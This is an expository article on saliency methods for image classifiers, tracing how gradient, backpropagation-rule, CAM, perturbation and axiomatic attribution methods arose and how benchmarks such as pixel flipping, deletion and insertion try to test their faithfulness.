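# Saliency methods and the benchmarks that test them

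## What is a saliency map, and what would make one correct?

A saliency map shows which parts of an input picture mattered to a neural network's output, such as the label "cow" for a photograph or "tumour" for a scan. The map gives each pixel or region an importance score, usually drawn as warm colours over the original picture. Papers also call the map a heatmap or an attribution map, and each score an attribution. A saliency method is the procedure that computes the scores.

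Researchers have proposed dozens of saliency methods since 2013, largely so that people can check what a model's decisions are based on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist, who would likely trust a machine's cancer diagnosis if she learned that it was based on tissue she also considers cancerous. Her trust is justified only if the map is right, and different methods often disagree. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies four explanation methods to one diabetes prediction, made by a network from a table of medical measurements. One method counted the patient's body mass index as evidence for diabetes, and another counted it as evidence against. Either at least one method is wrong or the methods measure different things. Researchers build benchmarks for saliency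 methods to try to settle such disagreements by testing.

"Saliency" also has an older use in vision research, where a saliency map predicts which parts of a scene draw the human eye first. Researchers can check such a map by showing people the picture and recording where they look with an eye tracker. The newer kind of map concerns a model's output, so where people look has no bearing on whether it is correct.

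### From class score to map

An image classifier takes in the numbers that make up an image, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes one number, the class score, for each possible class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a method that textbooks still teach. It starts with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image, w the list of weights and b a constant. The size of each weight then gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but it behaves almost like one for very small changes to a given image. The weights in this approximation are the gradient of the class score, ∂S/∂I, which gives the rate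 at which the score changes when each pixel alone changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the rate at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three colour channels if the image is in colour.

A saliency map is a post hoc explanation, which means people compute it after a model is trained, without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree.

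The gradient map is also local, since the approximation holds only near one image. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warned that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, and that talk of what a model is "focusing on" may mislead. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". That description overstates what a gradient measures, which is the effect of a small change and only one of the things a person might want to know.

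### One model, three answers

A model with two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let f = 2a + b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. At a = 1 and b = 4, the output is 6. Here are three reasonable ways to score the pixels.

| Calculation | Score for a | Score for b | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | Which input moves the output most per unit of change? |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 4 | How much of the output of 6 did each input supply? |
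| Replacement by the baseline (0, 4) | 2 | 0 | How far does the output fall when an input goes to its reference value? |

Every row correctly describes the same function at the same point, but the rows credit a and b differently. The gradient ranks a above b, and multiplying it by the inputs reverses the order. The last row needs a baseline input, a reference that represents the absence of information. Setting a to its baseline of 0 lowers the output from 6 to 4. The input b is already at its baseline of 4, so it gets no credit.

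That last row differs from gradient times input only because of the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), replacement would also have given 2 and 4. For images the usual baseline is a black picture, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a method that measures the difference from black fails to highlight a black object.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. Its model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a slow investment plus 10 times a fast one. The gradient favours the fast investment by about ten to one, which is useful for deciding where to put an extra dollar. But if the person has already put $100,000 into the slow investment and $1,000 into the fast one,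 the slow one supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the fast one supplies $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the last figure, evidently a slip, since the shares have to add up.) This reverses the ranking, so the gradient would be a bad account of where the money came from.

In the small example, the gradient scores stay at 2 and 1 whatever the values of a and b, so they cannot also add up to an output that changes with a and b. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves a general result for piecewise-linear models, which include many common networks. No saliency map for these models can satisfy even weak forms of both the requirement that scores reflect local sensitivity and the requirement that they account for the whole output.

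Requiring the scores to add up to the prediction doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues observe that a prediction is one number while a map has a score for every input, so infinitely many maps meet this requirement. For example, if a model has two inputs and its output is 6, the scores could be (2, 4), (3, 3) or (6, 0). Method designers therefore add further requirements, which narrow the choice but don't guarantee a useful map.

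A saliency map can only be correct as the answer to a stated question, and this affects how methods should be tested. A test that treats the gradient as the correct answer will give a low score to a method designed to divide the output among the input features. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) raises this objection to one earlier evaluation.

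### Faithful maps and convincing maps

Suppose most of the cows in a classifier's training photographs stood on grass. Grass then predicts the label "cow" nearly as well as the animal does, so the classifier may end up relying on it. In that case, a saliency map that highlights the cow in a correctly labeled photograph misrepresents the model, though most people would find it convincing. An accurate map would highlight the grass, which would look like a malfunction.

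Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the two standard terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The map that highlights the cow is plausible but unfaithful, and the reverse is true of the map that highlights the pasture. The cow example is invented, but Wang and colleagues recount a real case in which a model used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies.

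When a saliency map highlights the pasture, a viewer cannot tell whether the model or the method is at fault, because the map would look the same in either case. Ancona and colleagues give this as the reason attribution methods are hard to evaluate. They add that people who judge maps by eye will favour those that match their expectations over others that may be closer to the network's behaviour. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly describes early practice, in which viewers who saw the map highlight the object concluded that the network had used the object and accepted the method.

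Simonyan and colleagues expected the marked pixels to "correspond to the object location". They entered their method in a 2013 contest for finding objects in photographs, adding a colour-based step to turn each map into an outline, and reached an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had been trained only on image labels, which don't say where the objects are, so the result is some evidence that the network responded to the objects. It is weak evidence about the maps, because when a map missed the object, nobody could tell from the contest score whether the method had failed or the network had been using something else.

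Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in faithfulness tests. Their paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to saliency maps. Anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it. They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people do their jobs. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model works. The danger is clearest in court, where a judge might mistake an explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

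They doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation loses something by simplifying, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing. Saliency maps need that allowance because they give each pixel a single score, which can't show how pixels act together. Ideally, the scores of any group of pixels would add up to the change in the model's output when the whole group is removed. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared all meet this condition, for groups of every size, only when the model behaves linearly.

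### Three things called ground truth

Checking a classifier is easier than checking a saliency map. People have labelled the test photographs, the classifier does not see the labels, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies this hidden label as what the usual evaluation of explanations lacks. The label "cow" can be used to check the classifier's answer, but it does not record whether the classifier used the pixels showing the horns or those showing the pasture.

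Papers use the phrase "ground truth" for explanations in different senses, and often they mean the regions that people marked. For example, annotators draw a box around a cow, and the map scores well if its bright pixels fall inside. This measures agreement with the annotators, so a correct map for a classifier that relies on grass should score badly. Rawal and colleagues complain that image explanations are often judged good for picking the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. The same objection applies to expert knowledge. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) discusses an evaluation that compared a cancer model's attributions with established science, and notes that an accurate model may rely on other signals.

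The phrase can also mean what predicts the label in the data. In the cow photographs, both the animal and the grass do, regardless of which one a particular classifier uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that what predicts the label can differ greatly from what a model uses. They trained a linear model on health survey records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Attributions that follow the correlations in the data still gave body mass index some of the credit, while attributions that follow the model gave it none.

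Chen and colleagues defend both attributions that are true to the model and attributions that are true to the data. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned her down needs the first kind. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model. When Chen and colleagues simulated such a search, with 40 causal genes among 1,000, attributions true to the data recovered more of the causal genes.

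Faithfulness concerns only what the model uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take this as their standard, even for a model that relies on a spurious correlation, and they measure it by intervention. Remove one part of the input, run the model again, and record the difference:

importance of a part = f(whole input) − f(input without that part)

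If the cow score drops sharply without the pasture and barely changes without the cow, the model was using the pasture. This is hard to test on a real photograph, because whoever removes the cow has to paint something in its place, and the edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data. The result also depends on what fills the gap, because the formula is the same replacement calculation as in the two-input example. Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning, since a model can give weight to a feature that carries no information about the label, merely to cancel noise in another feature.

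An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the trained model depends on it, and then checking whether a saliency method marks it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such a test for text classifiers. It argues that the planted shortcut provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotation alone cannot provide. The same argument applies to images.

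A benchmark turns such a test into one that many groups can run and compare, using shared data, a shared task and a shared score. The usual example is ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in image recognition. Its 2013 contest gave every entrant the same 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and ranked them by the same error rates. For explanations, Rawal and colleagues list the ingredients as a dataset, a model, an explanation method and a quality score averaged over the dataset. If only the method varies, methods from different laboratories can be compared. In 2017 Ancona and colleagues still gave the lack of a common benchmark as one reason why nobody had made a comprehensive comparison. Data and trained models are easy to share, but the score is hard to design because its designer has to decide whether a correct map is one that matches the annotators,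 the data or the model.

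## Why have so many saliency methods been invented?

Most saliency methods were created by changing one step of an existing method's calculation to fix a fault, then giving the result a new name. There are now many of them. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 of the most widely used methods, and *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) shows nine different maps of one photograph of a dog. Neither paper covers every method.

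Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge that a 2010 paper had already used derivatives to explain a classifier's individual decisions. Demand for such explanations grew after 2012, when a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, and nobody could explain why it did so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called this "deeply unsatisfactory" because it left designers to improve networks by trial and error.

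### Running a network backwards

A convolutional network repeats a few operations many times. It slides small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A rectifier, or ReLU, sets the negative numbers to zero. Max pooling then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.

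Zeiler and Fergus built a procedure called Deconvnet that reverses these steps. The user picks one number in a feature map, sets everything else in that layer to zero, and sends the number back through the network to the pixels. At each layer, the procedure puts the signal back where the pooling maximum was, sets negative values to zero, and applies the same filters flipped. The network stores the positions of the maxima, called switches, during the forward pass. The result is a fragment of the picture that shows which pattern activated the feature.

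The evidence for Deconvnet was mostly pictures, but Zeiler and Fergus also used them to improve the 2012 winner. They saw that its first layer covered medium-sized detail poorly and that its second layer contained artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and halved the step between filter positions, which made the classifier more accurate. This is good evidence that the pictures help designers, though it doesn't show that any particular picture is correct.

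The same paper introduced occlusion, which needs no backward pass. This method slides a grey square across the picture, runs the classifier at each position, and records how far the probability of the class falls.

Zeiler and Fergus showed three examples of how covering part of an image with a square changed a classifier's output. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the classifier predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. A picture of what activates a feature may therefore reveal little about what determined the class.

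The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues followed a month later and dealt with both problems. It starts from the class score instead of an inner feature, and it needs only one backward pass, while occlusion needs a new forward pass for every position of the square. Simonyan and colleagues also showed that Deconvnet was nearly the same calculation. Both methods send a signal back through the same flipped filters and pooling positions, and differ only at the rectifiers.

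That small difference soon led to another method. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) designed a network with no pooling layers, so Deconvnet had no switches to use and its pictures of the higher layers no longer showed any recognisable structure. They therefore combined the two rectifier rules and called the result guided backpropagation.

Suppose three rectifiers receive the inputs 3, −1 and 2 in the forward pass and the signals −2, 4 and 5 in the backward pass.

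| Method | A signal passes a rectifier if | Signals that come through |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input on the way up was positive | −2, 0, 5 |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | 0, 4, 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | 0, 0, 5 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that only the gradient rule gives a true rate of change. They argued for guided backpropagation because its pictures were sharper and cleaner. Most of their paper is about network design, where they measure classification error to a hundredth of a percentage point, but they judged the saliency method by eye. Wang and colleagues point out that because guided backpropagation discards every negative signal, it cannot show what counted against a class. It also failed later tests in which researchers scrambled the network's weights.

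### Dividing up the score

A gradient tells you how the output would change, but it has no direct relationship to the size of the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, made this objection and proposed to share out the output itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and hands it back layer by layer, so that the total stays the same all the way down:

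f(x) = sum of relevance in the top layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

A neuron k with relevance R_k gives each of its inputs i the share

R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where a_i is the input's activation and w_ik is the weight of its connection to k. The share is proportional to what the input contributed. If two inputs contributed 8 and −2 to a neuron with relevance 3, they receive 4 and −1.

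The formula produces very large values when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has relevance 3 and its inputs contribute 8 and −7.9, the sum is only 0.1, and the inputs receive 240 and −237. Bach and colleagues noted that the rule needs adapting where the sum is zero, and there are several ways to do this. The ε-rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the sum. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. For this neuron, the rules give the following.

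| Rule | Input contributing 8 | Input contributing −7.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 240 | −237 | 3 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 21.8 | −21.5 | 0.3 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The ε-rule keeps relevance values from growing too large, but it loses most of the relevance, which LRP was designed to conserve. Users also mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, describes using the ε-rule in the final classification layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

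Bach and colleagues tested their saliency maps on handwritten digits. When they inverted the pixels with the highest scores, the prediction of the correct digit fell sharply. Inverting pixels with scores near zero had little effect. They did not judge the maps by whether the bright pixels lay on the digit, because blank space can also be evidence. For example, the gap on the left of a 3 helps distinguish it from an 8. They also acknowledged that digits slightly favour their method, since people and networks are likely to rely on similar cues in such a simple task.

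### Maps from the last layer

The higher layers of a network respond to larger things. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and the fifth to whole dogs and keyboards. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses this by building its map from the last feature maps, which loses fine detail.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes the network it needs. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages:

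class score = Σ_k w_k × (average of feature map k)

The weights can just as well come before the averaging, and then they produce a map whose average is the class score:

CAM(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

Suppose one feature map responds to fur and has weight 2 for the class "dog", while another responds to wheels and has weight −1. A spot where the fur map has the value 3 gets a score of 6, and a spot where the wheel map has the value 2 gets a score of −2.

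Abhishek and Kamath present CAM as a response to the trouble that Deconvnet and guided backpropagation have with negative evidence. The CAM paper's title suggests a different aim, locating objects, and its main evidence was also object localisation. Reviews probably make the history of saliency methods look more like an orderly series of fixes than it did to the people involved.

CAM works only if the averaging layer comes directly after the last convolutional layer, and many networks are built otherwise. In 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues removed this condition with Grad-CAM. They compute each weight as the average gradient of the class score S over the feature map A_k:

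w_k = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A_k

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

The final rectifier keeps only evidence for the class, so the wheels in the example would be blank on the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps on object localisation and also ran user studies.

Grad-CAM in turn had faults that other methods tried to fix. Its maps are coarse because the last feature maps are small grids stretched over the whole picture. Its inventors proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map and so shares that method's weaknesses. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients at each position separately to handle pictures with several copies of an object. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the picture with each feature map and weights that map by the mask's effect on the class score. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) lists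 seven members of the CAM family.

### Hiding parts of the picture

All these methods except occlusion need access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME in 2016 to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. For an image it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture with some patches hidden, and run the model on each.
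3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs, with one coefficient per patch. The coefficients are the attributions.

Like the gradient map, LIME approximates the model near a single picture with a simple linear one. LIME's approximation covers pictures with whole patches missing, whereas a gradient describes only tiny changes. Much of Ribeiro and colleagues' evidence came from experiments with users. Their work is also the source of the model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow.

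LIME's maps follow the borders of the patches, however those happen to fall. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, has no patches. It covers the picture with many random masks, records the class score each time, and averages the masks using the scores as weights:

importance of a pixel = average of (class score for the masked picture × value of the mask at that pixel)

A pixel therefore scores high if the class score tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The published version also divides by how often the pixel is visible, which doesn't change the ranking. Trędowicz and colleagues credit RISE with establishing the insertion and deletion metrics, in which a tester restores or removes pixels in order of importance and records the class score. RISE's inventors thus supplied a quantitative test along with their method, although both hide pixels in much the same way.

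Methods that don't look inside the network take more computing time. The slowest in Abhishek and Kamath's review is a variant of occlusion by Zintgraf and colleagues, which replaces each patch with content sampled to fit its surroundings. This is more careful than using a grey square, but it took 70 minutes per picture on one common network. Fong and Vedaldi avoided random trials by searching directly for a small, smooth mask that lowers the class score when it blurs the picture.

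### Rules that a method should obey

Another fault of gradients is that they can be zero even when the input matters, which researchers call saturation. For example, let f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the output is 1, and without the input (x = 0) it would be 0, so the input accounts for the whole output. But the function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient map would show nothing.

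Sundararajan, Taly and Yan responded in 2017 with Integrated Gradients. They argued from axioms, meaning properties that any acceptable method should have, and used example pictures as illustration. Their method starts at a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

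The best known of the axioms is completeness. It requires that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

Σ_i a_i = f(x) − f(x′)

As a check, let f = a²b, with the input at a = 2, b = 3 and the baseline at (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 12. A fraction t of the way along the path, a = 2t and b = 3t. The gradient for a is 2ab = 12t², which averages 4 over the path, and multiplying by the change in a gives an attribution of 4 × 2 = 8. The gradient for b is a² = 4t², which averages 4/3, so the attribution for b is 4/3 × 3 = 4. The attributions add up to 12, as completeness requires.

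Wang and colleagues list further axioms. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if changing it changes the prediction, and a score of zero if the model doesn't depend on it. Plain gradients violate sensitivity in the flat example. Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry requires equal scores for two interchangeable features with equal values.

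SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in the same year, satisfies completeness differently. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. For f = a²b, the first input revealed changes nothing because the other is still zero, and the second adds all 12. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 6.

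| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| SHAP | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both account for the output exactly, but they give different answers about whether a mattered more than b. Axioms rule out some answers, such as the total of 36, but leave more than one possible. Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a user study that compared its scores with human intuition. Ten patches can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so programs estimate SHAP's average from a sample of them.

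Some repairs had no axiom behind them. Gradient maps of photographs look speckled, because the gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical pictures. Smilkov and colleagues smoothed this out in 2017 with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is any saliency method, n is the number of noisy copies, and each copy has different noise. The main evidence for SmoothGrad was that its maps looked cleaner. Klein and colleagues tested it as an add-on to other methods and found that the maps became more compact, but with no substantial gain in faithfulness or stability. An earlier study had reported improvements.

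### Why the list kept growing

Most of the faults reported in earlier methods were real, and some of the new methods made progress on them. That doesn't explain why people kept using the old methods after their successors arrived, or why there are seven kinds of CAM.

One reason is that a new backward rule is easy to write. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) finds that the methods in the Deconvnet family differ mainly in how they pass a signal through the rectifiers and the convolutional layers. Changing one condition can make a new method. RectGrad, for example, multiplies each arriving signal by the rectifier's output and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a threshold. For the three rectifiers above, the products are −6, 0 and 10, so a threshold of 5 gives the same result as guided backpropagation and a threshold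 of 12 blocks everything. Judging by their formulas, many methods clearly took little work to create, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

The number of named saliency methods overstates the number of different calculations, because researchers sometimes invent the same rule twice. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that Excitation Backprop is the same rule as LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. Wang and colleagues report that LRP with the ε-rule equals gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if one ignores the small stabilising constant.

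The best-documented reason is that methods leave design choices open, and different choices produce different methods. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints and said that different algorithms with different results could satisfy them. Integrated Gradients leaves the user to choose a baseline and a path, and each choice can become the basis of a new paper. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) compares its new method with Integrated Gradients and four methods derived from it, including one that picks the path adaptively and one whose path runs from a blurred picture to a sharp one. Because infinitely many maps satisfy completeness, it is always possible to invent another method that satisfies it.

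A shared test might have reduced the number of saliency methods in use, but for years none did. Klein and colleagues tabulated 18 studies that evaluate saliency methods and found gaps and contradictions. Grad-CAM, for example, did well or badly depending on the setup. In Klein and colleagues' own comparison, Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, performed best, though none of the 18 studies had examined it. Murphy and Shrestha still include the plain gradient map from 2013 in their comparisons, but this is weaker evidence that testing failed to eliminate methods, because researchers often keep an old method as a baseline after they stop recommending it. The contradictory results show that a practitioner who read the literature would have had trouble ruling out any popular method, but they don't prove that a better test would have stopped researchers from inventing new ones.

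Attractive pictures may also persuade reviewers, but the evidence is only about how researchers develop and test methods. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls it a major limitation of visualisation that researchers typically judge their own methods' results by looking at them. Klein and colleagues also tuned the settings of the methods in their benchmark by eye, and describe this as common practice. Finding out what persuaded reviewers would require review records, or an experiment that showed them one method with better and worse pictures. Pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the inventors of LRP, CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE all offered other evidence.

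New network designs have been a steadier and well-documented cause of new methods. Guided backpropagation exists because one laboratory removed the pooling layers from its network, and Grad-CAM exists because most networks lacked the averaging layer that CAM needs. The vision transformer caused more problems for existing methods. It cuts a picture into patches and mixes information between them in a step called attention, using weights that depend on the picture. It also rescales the numbers for each patch by their own mean and spread. LRP divides relevance according to activations multiplied by fixed weights, but a transformer's effective weights change with the input, so the pixel scores no longer add up to the output.

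Several groups have repaired this. One approach holds the attention weights and the rescaling fixed at their values for the given picture, then applies LRP as before. Another, AttnLRP (2024), also sends relevance back through the calculation of the attention weights. Other researchers built methods directly from the attention weights, and these cannot be applied to older networks. Three of the 17 methods that Klein and colleagues compared are of this kind.

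### Three methods from 2026

Another repair, by Murphy and Shrestha, addresses the straight path that Integrated Gradients takes from the baseline to the picture. Most points on this path are images no camera would produce, such as a nearly black version of the photograph, yet the model's response to them counts as much as its response to the real picture. To demonstrate the problem, they computed Integrated Gradients scores for a function of two inputs at one fixed point while moving a bump in the function around a distant circle. The function stayed the same near the point, but the scores shifted substantially whenever the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the point.

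Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces the single image at each step with a cloud of noisy images. Every pixel begins as pure noise, then its average moves towards the true value as the noise shrinks. The method adds up the gradients of the model's average output over the cloud. Averaging reduces the influence of a distant bump but doesn't remove it. The attributions remain complete, but they add up to a change in the average output over noisy images, whereas those of Integrated Gradients add up to a change in the output itself. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two kinds of network, Reveal-IG came first or second on every metric the paper reports.

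Trędowicz and colleagues object to a larger group of methods, including the gradient map and Integrated Gradients. They argue that these methods measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, whereas a user may want to know which pixels are enough to produce it. For example, a small change to one of a dog's ears may move the score a lot, even though that ear isn't needed because the other carries the same information.

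Their method, SEAMS, descends from Fong and Vedaldi's masks but keeps pixels where theirs removed them. It searches for a small mask that leaves the model's output almost unchanged when other content replaces everything outside the mask. In simplified form, it minimises

(output for the masked picture − original output)² + λ × size of the mask

where λ sets the price of keeping more pixels. The replacement content is partly a heavy blur of the same picture and partly a distorted copy of it, which should stop the search from relying on leftover colour and texture. The resulting masks are compact, barely depend on the random starting point, and do competitively on insertion and deletion. They are also slow to compute, at 2,000 rounds of optimisation per picture, and "enough" means enough given that particular filling.

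*Playing the Network Backward* describes the saliency literature as a "zoo of recipes" with no common framework for comparing the calculations. It recasts the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output, and at each neuron the player whose turn it is either stops or chooses which input to visit next. If the connection to that input has a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. A pixel's attribution comes from how much of the play reaches it on one player's turns, minus how much reaches it on the other's. Optimal play reproduces the gradient exactly under one set of rules and every version of the αβ-rule under another.

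A framework like this could shorten the list of saliency methods, because researchers can use it to show that two methods are the same calculation or to measure how much they differ, but so far it has also added to the list. Any change in how the players behave, such as making them avoid risky routes, produces a new backward rule, and the paper tries five such settings. One of the resulting LRP variants beat every other method in the comparison on a localisation score for a vision transformer.

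## How are saliency methods tested when the right answer is unknown?

On an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network used. Researchers therefore compare saliency methods using proxy metrics, which are scores they expect to rise or fall with faithfulness. Some measure how the network's output changes when the picture is damaged where the map is brightest. Others measure whether the brightest part of the map lies on the object.

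### Removing pixels in order

Researchers now call the digit test of Bach and colleagues, which inverted the highest-scoring pixels, pixel flipping. Inverting suits pixels that are either black or white, but colour photographs need something else. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced squares of 9×9 pixels with random colours, starting with the square that the map scored highest. Their score is the average fall in the output over all the steps, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

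AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_k [f(original picture) − f(picture after k replacements)], for k = 0 to L

A larger value is better. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares per picture, about 16% of its area, in 5,040 pictures from each of three collections, and compared every method with a random order of squares. LRP scored highest on all three collections, and Deconvnet came closest to it. On one collection, the gradient map did worse than the random order. The network had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are less reliable on unfamiliar pictures. All five researchers had also worked on LRP, but they argue that the test does not depend on relevance adding up to the output, the property LRP was built around.

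*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two most popular scores of this kind, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the tester sets pixels to zero in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. For insertion, the tester starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early.

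Here is an invented example with two maps of the same photograph.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The area is the sum, over all steps, of the average probability at the step's two ends times the step's width. For the first row this gives 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.25. Map A has the better score on both measures. Real scores tend to be closer together. With one common network on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion scores of 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion scores of 0.727 and 0.677.

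Both scores rest on the assumption that the output changes because the network loses or gains information it was using. Petsiuk and colleagues recognized that this assumption can fail. Restoring an oval region on a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and the network may classify the shape as a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion to avoid these edges. For deletion, they filled the holes with a constant value instead, because a good network can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

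### Pictures unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is an out-of-distribution input. Wang and colleagues point out that the prediction may drop because important pixels are gone or because the removal added noise, and that it is hard to tell which.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the original fall came from the network's unfamiliarity with them.

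Which method scores best can also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs. They filled the holes with noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and other content, and the ranking of the methods changed with the filling.

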